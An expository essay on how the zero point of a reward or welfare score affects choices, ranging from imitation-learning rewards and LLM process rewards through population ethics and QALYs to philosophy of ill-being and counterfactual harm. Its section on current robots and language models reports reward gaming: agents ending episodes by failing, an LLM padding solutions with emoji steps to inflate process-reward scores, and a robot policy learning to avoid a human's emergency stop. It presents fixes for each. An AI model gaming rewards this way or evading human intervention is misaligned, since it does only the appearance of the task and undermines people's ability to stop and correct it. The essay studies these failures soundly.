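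They tested these rewards in five small grid worlds. Only success ends the episode in two of them, while in the other three the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door or stepping into lava. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded. The last column gives results for a remedy that Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed, in which the discriminator also learns a reward for the ended state.

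| Task | What ends the episode | −log(1 − D) | log D | Neutral | Learned reward for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors | 0% | 93% | 97% | 26% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, even if the red one is still shut | 0% | 83% | 91% | 70% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 85% | 97% | 76% |

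The positive reward failed almost completely, and its episodes ran until the time limit. The evidence against the negative reward is weaker, because it still succeeded in at least 83% of runs and each figure comes from only three training runs. The results for the learned reward bear more directly on harm. All endings lead to the same ended state, so the same number has to score both reaching the goal and touching the lava.

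*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to two test tasks. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or leave early for a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two published implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 task and did worse than random behaviour in the −1 task. A third implementation did the reverse. A researcher who had tried only one task could have concluded that an implementation had learned to imitate the expert, when its learned reward just happened to have the right sign for that task.

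The neutral reward does not work well on every task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, mostly walking and running. The always-positive −log(1 − D) did well on all six, while the neutral reward scored about zero on three and poorly on a fourth. This may be because, as Kostrikov and colleagues had suggested, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps early in training, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode by falling over.

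Wang's results also show the effect of raising a reward by roughly a constant. The reward D runs from 0 to 1, and e^D runs from 1 to about 2.7. On a four-legged walking task, D gave a normalised score of 1.11 and e^D gave −0.01. On the two tasks where episodes always have the same length, all eight formulas did about equally well, as expected from the rule about equal numbers of terms.

### Current robots and language models

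Designers still have to correct for the zero point. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pi-0.5, a large model that controls robot arms, with a reward learned from demonstrations. They warn that positive rewards give an agent an incentive to "stay alive" and never complete the task, so they subtract the highest reward found in the demonstrations and set any remaining positive values to zero. This suits their simulated tasks, where success ends the episode early. If dropping a glass also ended the episode, negative rewards could favour dropping it.

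*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes agents that learned to end episodes early by failing. Suppose every state carries a penalty of 10 except success, which carries none. A run that passes through six states before succeeding has a total penalty of 60, and a run that fails in its third state has a total of 30, so failure looks better. If the failed run were also penalized 10 for each of the four steps it avoided, its total would be 70, which is worse than the successful run's.

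The effect can appear even when the designers add no reward or penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can press an emergency stop while a policy is running. The researchers set the reward for these interventions to zero and treated each stop as the end of the episode. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, because a stop removed all the reward it could have earned later. Avoiding stops interfered with its task, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers fixed this by ending the run but still counting the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

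When a language model is trained to reason, a process reward model can score each step of a solution, and training adds up the scores. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained this way on mathematics problems wrote more and more needless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, because each one earned a positive score. One padded solution scored 146 in total. The paper's "Clip" method subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at 0, so an extra step can never raise the total.

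Moving the zero point can also push a model to write fewer steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training setup that subtracted other answers' average reward per step from each step's reward. This penalised answers with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step. The paper's own method values a solution by its worst step instead of adding up scores, so adding a constant to every step raises every solution's value by the same amount, however long it is. Before training, the model averaged 39.5% on five mathematics tests. With summed scores, training collapsed by training step 25, and the average later fell to about 30%. Scoring by the worst step raised it from 39.5% to 49.3%.

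### Adding people

A score that adds up over people has the same problem as one that adds up over steps. Suppose that a designer adds up the credit for freedom from pain, 8 − pain, over several people. For n people with pains h₁ to hₙ, the total is

(8 − h₁) + … + (8 − hₙ) = 8n − (h₁ + … + hₙ).

While the number of people, n, is fixed, 8n is a constant and doesn't affect choices. When n can change, each new person adds a bonus of 8. Adding a person with a pain of 7 therefore raises the credit score by 1, whereas it would lower a penalty score by 7.

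A nursing home could face this problem. Suppose it has ten residents, each with a pain of 2, and admitting five more would overstretch the staff and raise everyone's pain to 3. If each resident adds a credit of 8 minus their pain, the total rises from 60 to 75, which favours admitting them. If each resident instead adds a penalty equal to their pain, the total falls from −20 to −45, which favours turning them away. But the penalty would also favour turning away anyone in pain, even someone who would suffer more at home. The solution is to count the same fifteen people under both options, wherever they live. The number of terms is then fixed, so the credit and the penalty favour the same option.

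That solution isn't available when a choice determines whether someone will ever exist. In population ethics, the neutral level is the level of wellbeing at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. The simplest view adds up everyone's wellbeing and puts the neutral level at 0, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that this implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at a wellbeing of 1, would be better than ten billion people at a wellbeing of 100, because the totals are two trillion and one trillion.

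Some philosophers respond by raising the neutral level. If it is 5, each life at 1 counts −4, and the enormous population is no longer better. But adding ten people at 4 then counts −10, while adding one person at −3, whose life is bad for her, counts only −8. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion, because the rule ranks creating one miserable person above creating ten people whose lives are worth living. Averaging wellbeing instead of adding it up makes the zero point irrelevant, but if everyone is at −10, adding people at −8 raises the average even though their lives are bad.

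A score that is non-negative for each person and is summed over people sets the neutral level at or below the worst possible life, so adding a person can never lower the total. This is hard to defend on almost any view in the debate. Many people think there is no reason to create a happy person but a strong reason not to create a miserable one. On that view, a new life at wellbeing u adds min(0, u) to the total, so it counts only if it is bad, the reverse of a goods-only specification.

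### Health states worse than death

Health economists have to choose a zero point to evaluate any treatment that prolongs life. They commonly measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and states considered worse than being dead can have values below 0. In 1997 Paul Dolan published values, based on interviews with the British public, for the health states described by EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The worst state had a value of −0.594.

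To value a state that someone considers worse than death, the interviewers described a ten-year life that began in that state and ended in full health. They varied the number of healthy years, x, until the person found this life no better or worse than dying immediately. If v is the value of a year in the bad state, then

(10 − x)v + x = 0, so v = −x/(10 − x).

Someone who wanted five healthy years to make up for five bad ones gave the state a value of −1, and someone who wanted nine and three-quarter healthy years to make up for three bad months gave it −39. A few such answers could dominate an average, so the researchers replaced the formula with −x/10, where x is the number of healthy years, which can't fall below −1. This keeps each person's states in the same order but understates how bad they are. The first person's state is now valued at −0.5, so five years in it followed by five healthy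 years add up to +2.5, even though she had said this life was no better than dying.

An analyst could remove the negative values from Dolan's scale by adding 0.594 to every value, but would then have to count 0.594 for each year that a patient is dead. A state worth −0.5 would become worth 0.094. If the analyst left death at 0, a treatment that kept someone alive in that state for ten years would appear to gain 0.94 quality-adjusted life years, when on the original scale it loses 5.

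## Whether every bad is only a missing good

A reward function that scores only goods would leave nothing out if every bad were just the absence of a good. The patient in the nursing home has no pleasure when she is unconscious and none when she is in agony, yet agony is worse. If every bad is a missing good, she must have some good while unconscious that she lacks in agony.

### Evil as the lack of a due good

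The best-known version of the claim is the privation theory of evil. In the *Enchiridion*, written around 421, Augustine argued that disease and wounds are only the absence of health. A wound stops existing when it heals, rather than moving somewhere else, which he took to show that it was only a defect in the flesh, and the flesh itself is good. *On Pain and the Privation Theory of Evil* (Samet, 2012) explains that the theory also helped with a theological problem. If evil is not a thing, a good God did not create it, and there is no need to suppose that a rival evil god did.

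The argument about wounds also works in reverse. Health does not go somewhere else when a person falls ill, so one could equally conclude that health is the absence of disease.

In *The Distinction between Good and Evil*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas added that the absence of a good is a privation, and therefore an evil, only if the thing lacking it ought to have it. Otherwise, a man would be evil because he lacks the speed of a deer or the strength of a lion. Blindness is an evil in an animal that should be able to see.

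If the theory is true, it is easy to show why scoring goods would be enough. Suppose that a person ought to have an amount Mᵢ of each good and actually has gᵢ, which is no more than Mᵢ. The evil in her life is then the weighted sum of the shortfalls:

Σ wᵢ(Mᵢ − gᵢ) = Σ wᵢMᵢ − Σ wᵢgᵢ.

If the same people exist whatever one chooses, the first sum on the right is constant. Minimizing the evils is then the same as maximizing the goods, so a designer with a complete list of due goods could ignore evils.

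### Whether pain is a lack

Haratine notes that much of the modern literature on the theory is about apparent counterexamples such as pain. Samet quotes two critics. Todd Calder points out that the absence of pleasure is not itself pain, although it may cause pain. G. Stanley Kane compares a body in pain with one that has lost feeling, and observes that pain adds something new to a person's experience.

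Samet's reply begins with the neuroscience of pain. Pain has a sensory part, which registers where it is, how intense it is and whether it throbs or burns, and an emotional part, which is its unpleasantness. Patients who have taken morphine or have damage to certain brain areas can locate a pain and judge its intensity without minding it. In a 1997 study, Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to change how unpleasant people found hot water without changing how intense they judged the heat to be.

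She argues that pain seems too real to be an absence because of its sensory part, which has a place in the body and a measurable intensity. But pain is bad because of its unpleasantness, not its sensory part, which is useful, since people who cannot feel pain tend to die younger. Philosophers describe the unpleasantness in negative terms, as a condition that one wants to end or escape.

There is good evidence that the sensory and emotional parts of pain can be separated, but it does not follow that the emotional part is only a missing good. People also want to escape from a deafening noise, and a noise is not an absence of anything. In the hypnosis study, changes in unpleasantness came with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex but not in other pain areas, which suggests that the emotional part of pain is as real as the sensory part.

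Samet also considers the philosopher Adi Ophir's view that pain is an excess of sensation, which would make it the opposite of a lack. She answers that having more of a sensation is neutral in itself, and that the evil is being unable to make it stop. But being unable to stop a pleasant sensation is not obviously an evil, so the inability cannot be the whole explanation.

Severe pain also destroys good things. Drawing on Elaine Scarry's work on torture, Samet describes how pain drives out thought and reduces speech to groans and cries, until the victim is conscious of nothing but her body. These losses are serious, but they don't fully account for why pain is bad. An unconscious patient has lost speech and thought more completely without being in pain, and a toothache hurts even when the person can still think and speak.

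Other defenders name different missing goods. Aquinas held that sorrow is an evil in itself because an appetite troubled by a present evil cannot rest in the good. If "rest" means enjoying something good, the unconscious patient lacks it too. If it only means being undisturbed, she has it, but then the missing good is just the absence of distress.

Patrick Lee defended the theory against the philosopher John Crosby in *Evil as Such Is a Privation* (2007). He held that pain is good when it warns of an injury, and that pain that warns of nothing is a disorder and therefore a privation. But the pain of touching a hot stove is bad to experience even though it is a useful warning. And when a damaged nerve causes pointless pain, the pain is distinct from the damage, even if the damage is a privation.

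Some philosophers who admire Augustine have given up this part of his theory. In *Corruptio Boni*, de Ray (2024) argues that it still faces serious difficulties and uses Augustine's other writings to reconstruct an alternative theory, in which evil is the corruption of something good. This alternative would help a goods-only specification only if corruption always lowered the amount of some good on its list.

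### Value as the fulfilment of a concept

Robert S. Hartman, an American philosopher who died in 1973, tried to give the study of value a mathematical basis. The Hartman Institute's *Defining "Formal Axiology"* (2008) summarises the basic principle of his formal axiology: good is the fulfilment of a concept. The concept of a chair might include having a seat, a back and legs and being able to support a person. A chair with all four attributes is a good chair, and one without a back has only three.

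The lowest possible score on this measure is zero, which an object gets when it has none of the attributes in its concept. Hartman's definition is therefore close to a goods-only specification, with those attributes as the goods.

The view that a thing is good when it has every attribute in its concept gives strange results for bad kinds of things. An act of torture that has every attribute in the concept of torture is a good example of torture, and a bungled attempt that hardly hurts is a worse one. Samet similarly notes that to a torturer, or to a scientist testing painkillers, a "good" pain is one that really hurts.

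A defender of Hartman can reply that good torture is good only *as torture*, and that the victim should instead be scored against the concept of a person. If that concept includes freedom from agony, torture lowers her score, but only because someone listed the absence of a harm as a good property. If it does not, torture lowers her score only through its other effects, such as the loss of sleep or of the use of her hands.

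Hartman's mathematics creates a further difficulty. Edwards, in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Value and Valuation*, explains that Hartman tied different kinds of value to the number of attributes in a concept. Systemic values, such as those of ideas and rules, involve a finite number. Extrinsic values, such as those of everyday objects, involve at most a countable infinity, as many as there are whole numbers. Intrinsic values, such as those of individual persons, involve an uncountable infinity. But removing even a countable infinity of elements from an uncountable set leaves a set of the same size, so on this measure a torture victim who loses her health, sleep and speech is worth exactly as much as before. That may be right about human worth, but it means the measure cannot show how badly her life is going.

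Edwards finds at least four meanings of "intrinsic value" in Hartman's work and notes that Hartman almost never used the term in its traditional sense of being valuable for its own sake. The Hartman Institute calls the link with infinite numbers highly controversial and mentions a finite alternative by Mark A. Moore. A finite count would let torture lower the victim's score, but the lowest possible score would still be zero.

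Hartman also distinguished a value from a valuation, which is a person's way of relating to a value. This distinction might let him condemn a torturer for treating a person as if she had no value, but it would not explain why the pain of a kidney stone is bad, since that pain doesn't involve anyone treating another person badly.

### The opposite of knowledge

Kagan (2014) argues in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* that knowing everything that makes a life go well is not enough to know what makes one go badly. Philosophers who list the ingredients of a good life have often assumed that the ingredients of a bad one follow from that list.

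Kagan asks for "robust" bads, which lower a person's wellbeing instead of merely failing to raise it. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard makes this distinction precise by counting a feature of a life as a bad if replacing it with a neutral feature would make the life better. In one of his examples, Ash loves chocolate but one day cannot taste it. His life is worse than if he had enjoyed the chocolate, but replacing the tasteless experience with something neutral would not improve it, so he has only missed a good. If Laila breaks her arm, replacing the pain with something neutral would improve her life, so the pain is a bad, even if her day goes well overall.

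The distinction affects how bad a life can be. Woodard cites Wayne Sumner's view that missing goods can reduce the value of a life to zero but not below it. A sum of goods also cannot fall below zero. If some lives are worse than neutral, they must contain something bad besides missing goods.

Kagan's main illustration is knowledge. Suppose knowledge is good for a person in itself, and ignorance, its obvious opposite, is bad for her in itself. Heathwood (2022) points out in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* that even the most learned person is ignorant of infinitely many truths. If her ignorance of each one were bad for her, every human life would be infinitely bad.

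False belief is another candidate, and so is unjustified belief. A belief can have either fault without the other. A gambler who guesses the winning horse has a true but unjustified belief, and a historian fooled by a skilful forgery may have a justified but false one. One could also count a belief as bad only when it has both faults. The claim that knowledge is good does not settle which of these people, if any, is worse off than someone with no opinion.

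According to Heathwood, one of Kagan's arguments rests on the general idea that when a good has two parts, taking away either part leaves only the absence of that good. Knowledge, on a traditional account, is a belief that is both true and justified. By the same reasoning, a belief that is false or unjustified may be only an absence of knowledge rather than a robust bad.

The philosopher Christopher Rice argues that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects are not basic bads, meaning things that lower wellbeing in themselves, even though their opposites often appear on lists of goods. They can still contain or lead to something bad, or get in the way of something good. Someone who wrongly believes that a distant star has six planets seems no worse off than a neighbour who has never thought about the star. An abusive marriage is much worse than no marriage, but the fear and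 humiliation in it and the friendships it prevents might explain the difference.

If Rice is right, a score that counts knowledge, friendship and achievement from zero upward treats them correctly. But his argument attributes the badness to other things, such as the fear in the abusive marriage. That fear still needs an explanation, and a specification without a term for it would miss it. Rice acknowledges that pain may seem an obvious basic bad.

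Even theories that count pain as a bad can omit other bads. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only basic good and pain the only basic bad, and Kagan thought that traditional hedonists had dealt with ill-being adequately. Heathwood disagrees, because nausea, dizziness and an itch that one cannot scratch are usually unpleasant without being painful. If the nursing home's score subtracted points only for pain, a day of severe nausea would not lower it.

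### Unmet desires and aversions

On the desire theory of wellbeing, it is good for a person to get what she wants. This theory is traditionally paired with the frustration view, on which it is bad for her not to get what she wants. Kagan objects that an unmet desire only deprives her of the benefit of having it met, so it isn't a robust bad.

Heathwood compares two cloudy days to argue that a bad can be more than a missing good. On the first day you do not care whether it is sunny, and on the second you want sunshine. Neither day contains a satisfied desire, but the second seems worse for you. If the first is neutral, the second must contain something that lowers your wellbeing.

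Suppose a person has n equally strong desires and s of them are satisfied. Giving 1 point for each satisfied desire produces a total of s, while subtracting 1 for each frustrated desire produces s − n. When n is fixed, the two totals rank outcomes in the same order, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. They can rank outcomes differently when a choice creates desires. If a radio advertisement makes the patient want a holiday she can never take, s stays the same but s − n falls by 1, so the credit-only score registers no harm.

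Heathwood defends the idea that frustration could be bad, but he tentatively favours another view. Aversion is the opposite of desire, so the opposite of a satisfied desire is an aversion to something that happens. On this "aversion view", rain is bad for a person who is averse to rain, but a lack of sunshine is not bad for her just because she wanted sunshine. Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, describes desire frustration as only the absence of desire satisfaction, and a satisfied aversion as the polar opposite of desire satisfaction, in the way that a negative charge is the opposite of a positive one.

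Kelley reaches the aversion view by a different argument. He imagines Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but has no talent for it. The frustration view explains why Jason's failure seems tragic, and Kelley thinks it can meet Kagan's objection, because wanting something makes it matter to a person whether it happens. But he denies that the failure would count as bad for Jason if it did not bother him at all. According to Kelley's "dissonance constraint", something can be bad for a person in itself only if she has a negative attitude towards it. Heathwood wonders whether Kelley, in relying on this constraint, assumes what he is supposed to prove.

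Their agreement matters more to the goods-only question than their dispute does. Having something one is averse to is bad without being a missing good, and pain is the clearest example. Kelley describes a standard desire-based account on which a sensation is painful because the person having it is averse to it. The patient in agony has a sensation she is strongly averse to. When she is unconscious, she has no such sensation, so she has nothing that is bad for her.

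### Toothache and human capacities

Perfectionists hold that a life goes well when a person develops and uses the capacities that make her the kind of being she is, such as reason. In its simplest form, this theory has no negative values. Thomas Hurka wrote in *Perfectionism* (1993) that "the theory's scale of quality must have zero as its lowest point", because nobody can have an essential human property to a negative degree.

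Fletcher, in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, argues that pain is a serious problem for perfectionism. A toothache exercises a person's capacity for sensation just as much as a massage does. If using that capacity makes the massage good, the toothache should be good too.

The philosopher Richard Kraut suggested that when we feel pain, our sensory system is not working as it should. That fits phantom limb pain, such as pain felt in an amputated leg. But Fletcher compares it with leg pain of the same intensity, length and quality caused by a real injury. The two pains are equally bad to have, even though the nerves are working properly in the injured leg. One could define a disordered system as one that makes people feel bad, but the theory would then be circular, because the disorder was supposed to explain why pain is bad.

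Gwen Bradford developed a more elaborate version in which a capacity can either fail to operate or operate and produce the wrong result. She calls the second "malfilment" and counts it as a bad in its own right. Nearly everyone aims to feel good, so a person in pain is failing at one of her aims. Fletcher accepts that this deals with the toothache and both kinds of leg pain, but he objects that it does not work for creatures that feel pain without having such goals. Infants are a likely example, and it would be very odd if a baby's pain were not bad for it just because the baby has no goals yet.

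Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, adds that taking away a suffering person's ability to reason while leaving the pain would not be a mercy. In his own solution, the aim is part of the experience. An unpleasant feeling presents getting rid of it as something to be done, and that aim goes unmet as long as the feeling lasts. The theory also covers infants, because it doesn't require a general goal of feeling good.

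Kauppinen counts only some failures as robust bads. If an archer aims well but a gust of wind carries the arrow away, he has only missed out on a good. If he shoots with no idea how to, the predictable failure is bad for him in itself, because he has used his reason poorly. Rice would count neither failure as a basic bad.

This leaves the question of why failing to end a pain should be so much worse than other failures. A natural answer is that pain is bad because of how it feels, which is also why we want it to end. Fletcher, who prefers a theory that lists goods and bads, can give that answer directly. Kauppinen can say that the feeling gives us the aim of ending the pain, but he still has to explain the badness by our failure to achieve that aim. Neither position supports a goods-only score, because even Kauppinen saves perfectionism from the objection by adding a robust bad, which Hurka's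 scale excludes.

### Goods as missing bads

Some philosophers reverse the privation theory and treat good as only the absence of bad. Arthur Schopenhauer described happiness as "the mere abolition of a desire and extinction of a pain" (quoted in Vinding, *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*). Ajantaival's *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (2023) surveys modern views of this sort, on which a life gets better only by containing less that is bad.

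These views differ about what is bad. In Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, it is the craving to change one's present experience. In Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, it is an unsatisfied preference, so creating a preference and then satisfying it gains nothing. Vinding shows that even a list of objective goods can take this form. Lacking autonomy, for example, would put someone below an untroubled state, but having it would not raise her above one.

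In the main argument for these views, Ajantaival argues that if wellbeing is the total of goods minus bads, a life with long periods of unbearable agony could be better than a completely untroubled one, provided it also contained enough pleasure. He finds this implausible. He also doubts that any experience is the true opposite of suffering, because what seems like a positive pleasure may be relief from boredom, hunger or some other discomfort we had barely noticed.

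The most direct objection, which Vinding discusses, is that tranquilism makes quiet contentment as good as the greatest joy. Vinding replies that this is less implausible from the point of view of someone who is content and does not feel that anything is missing. But tranquilism also makes dreamless sleep as good as either, and the reply is harder to apply there because a dreamless sleeper has no point of view.

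John Stuart Mill listed the absence of pain among the things that are good. Heathwood answers that it is good only by comparison with pain, while pleasure is a plausible candidate for something good in its own right. He also says that the absence of pleasure is bad only by comparison. His reasoning suggests another objection to the privation theory, and it counts against the reverse view that every good is only a missing bad.

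Ajantaival thinks critics rely too heavily on thought experiments, in which practical instincts about real life may distort people's judgement. He also complains that they tend to attack minimalist views about experience and ignore the others. That complaint is fair when applied to the common objection that an early death would be best for anyone who would otherwise suffer at all. Vinding notes that a minimalist can count premature death itself as a bad.

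Much of the evidence for minimalism supports only the weaker claim that suffering matters more than joy. Woodard cites Jamie Mayerfeld's comparison of anaesthesia with a drug that would give people joy as intense as the pain anaesthesia prevents. Mayerfeld thinks the drug would matter less than anaesthesia, and many people would agree. Vinding argues that even someone willing to endure a day of torture for ten years of bliss gives suffering thousands of times more weight than bliss. Both examples are compatible with joy having some value of its own, and a designer could reflect them by giving pain a larger weight than pleasure.

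In the nursing home example, a score for pleasure alone gives the patient in agony the same value as the unconscious patient. A score for pain alone gives the patient in agony −8 but gives both the content and unconscious patients 0.

### Which theories need a term for bads

The table shows what each theory would require of a score. A term for a bad could either subtract points when the bad is present or add points when it is absent.

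| Theory | What is bad in itself | Does the score need a term for bads? |
|---|---|---|
| Privation theory | Lacking a good that one ought to have | No |
| Hartman's axiology | Failing to fulfil a concept | No |
| Simple perfectionism | Nothing below zero | No |
| Objective list, on Rice's view | Not false belief, unhealthy relationships or failed projects | Not for these, but yes if pain is a basic bad |
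| Hedonism | Pain, or unpleasant experience in general | Yes |
| Desire theory, frustration view | Unmet desires | Yes, if choices can create or remove desires |
| Desire theory, aversion view | Getting what one is averse to | Yes |
| Bradford's and Kauppinen's perfectionism | Using a capacity and getting the wrong result, or an unmet aim within an experience | Yes |
| Minimalist views | Suffering, cravings, unmet preferences or other bads | Yes, and it needs no others |

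Pain is the hardest case for theories that treat every bad as a missing good. An unconscious person feels no pain, so if pain is the absence of some good, she must still have that good. This rules out pleasure, speech and thought, which she has lost. It can't be working nerves either, because an ordinary injury can hurt terribly while the nerves work properly. Freedom from pain fits, but nobody can measure it without measuring pain.

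## Harm as a loss compared with what would have happened

A thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize harms her, even though she is still rich and nothing in her life is bad in itself. According to the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely held account of harm, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it.

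On this account, harm is a difference between two levels of wellbeing, neither of which has to be negative, so a goods-only specification can represent some harms. In the nursing home, if soreness makes the patient miss her exercises after the fast lift, her score is 1 point lower than it would have been with the slow lift, which counts as a harm of 1. Otherwise her score is 1 point higher, which counts as a benefit of 1.

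The comparison picks up only losses in what the score measures, so the pain of the wrench still counts for nothing.

Identifying harm requires a baseline and a causal model as well as a score. The baseline is the alternative with which the act is compared, and someone has to choose it. The causal model describes how the patient's outcome depends on the robot's action and on facts about her. It is needed to work out how she would have fared under the alternative, because we can observe only what happened after the action the robot took.

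### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula for automated decisions. Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

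In the causal model, each patient has three independent traits. Half of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, so she would have died without treatment too. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient. Half of allergic patients are robust, so one in ten of all patients would die from treatment 2 but survive without it.

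| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The score measures only survival, a desirable property, and is never negative.

In general, suppose that an agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y. Let ā be the default action, which serves as the baseline, and let y* be an outcome that the default might have had. The harm is

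h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yₐ̄ = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every possible y*. The formula weights each loss by the probability that the default would have led to the better outcome, given what actually happened. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, b. Adding a constant to U changes neither quantity, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm:

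E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a].

For treatment 1 this is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm for the same amount of extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues replace U with a harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λh,

where λ says how much extra weight harm receives. With λ = 1, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.7.

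According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1. A patient who cares only about surviving and doesn't yet know her own traits has no reason to share that preference, since her chance of survival is 80% with either treatment. The preference makes sense for someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

Aversion to harm is also different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return never makes the trade, whatever the multiple. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, because its objective penalizes ordinary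 market swings as if the assistant had caused them. Another assistant subtracts λ times the expected harm, measured against leaving the investment alone. It multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is below about 12 and makes the trade when λ is higher.

### Objectives that look only at outcomes

Most training objectives are what Richens and colleagues call factual. They are expected values of a function J(a, x, y) of the action, context and outcome, with no term for what would have happened otherwise. Rewards, costs and scores learned from human feedback all have this form.

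Two theorems concern whether a factual objective can reliably avoid needless harm. An action, such as treatment 2, is "strictly harmful" if another action, such as treatment 1, has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorems assume that the user's utility is "outcome dependent" for the actions being compared, meaning that each action's best outcome is better than every other action's worst. Without this overlap, one could choose between the actions without learning anything about their results.

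Theorem 3 applies to an agent that maximises the user's own utility. If, in some context, that utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, then some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes this objective strictly harmful. Theorem 4 applies to any factual objective J. If the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then some such change makes maximising J strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards. Theorem 2 shows that maximising the harm-penalised utility with λ above 0 is not strictly harmful in any environment, provided the agent calculates harm with a correct causal model.

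A simplified case shows why Theorem 4 holds. Suppose 20% of patients die on drug A and 20% die on drug B. In the first hospital, those who die on A would have survived untreated, and those who die on B would have died anyway. In the second hospital, the reverse is true. Survival figures are identical in the two hospitals, so a factual objective gives each drug the same value in both. If it ranks A higher, it leads to needless harm in the first hospital, and if it ranks B higher, it does so in the second. If it ranks them equally, it permits the more harmful drug in both.

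Negative terms do not solve this problem, because J can already be as negative as its designer likes. Scoring each death −100 instead of 0 leaves treatments 1 and 2 tied, since the same number of patients die under both. A special penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would break the tie correctly here, but it could favour the wrong treatment if the environment changed. Recording the cause of death would not be enough either, because half of the patients who die of the allergy would have died of the disease. A score of pleasure minus pain also depends only on what actually happens, so it cannot show whether a patient in pain would have been in pain anyway.

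The theorems prove that a damaging change exists, but they don't show that one is likely. The proof of Theorem 4 also has to limit which actions the agent can choose from. Without that limit, an objective that rewarded only the default action would never be strictly harmful, because the default does no harm compared with itself.

### A drug dose

Richens and colleagues applied their formula to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a dose-response model that earlier researchers had fitted to randomised trials. Their default was a dose of zero. The dose with the highest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. In a separate calculation, they found that a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%.

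This study defines harm narrowly. Utility is the improvement in a patient's symptoms, so the drug harms her only if her symptoms improve less than they would have without it. A patient whose symptoms eased but who felt sick all day would count as having benefited.

The researchers also tried an objective that penalised variation in patients' responses. It favoured lower, less harmful doses without using any counterfactuals. They then changed the model so that outcomes varied widely among untreated patients and higher doses reduced the variation. The same objective now chose a dose that was both less effective and more harmful than the one that maximised expected utility.

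### What no trial can observe

The expected harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that robustness and allergy are independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. A trial could not distinguish these three cases, because the survival rates would be the same and no patient can both take the drug and go without it. Survival rates alone would also allow any harm from 0 to 0.2 for treatment 1, so telling the two treatments apart requires an account of how each one works.

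In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) make this a central objection to using counterfactual harm in medicine, and add that the comparisons can form a cycle. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease.

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1 in 6) | Still latent (5 in 6) |
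| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant infection (1 in 2) | Cure with side effects (1 in 2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Less resistant infection (5 in 6) | Cure without side effects (1 in 6) |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects. At least half of patients would be better off with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would be better off with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would be worse off with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

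The circle arises because this method counts how many patients are worse off and ignores how much worse off they are. Richens and colleagues' measure includes the size of each loss, which prevents such circles. If a hospital switches treatments only when the expected benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the expected harm, with λ at least 0, every switch raises expected utility, so a series of switches can never lead back to the original treatment.

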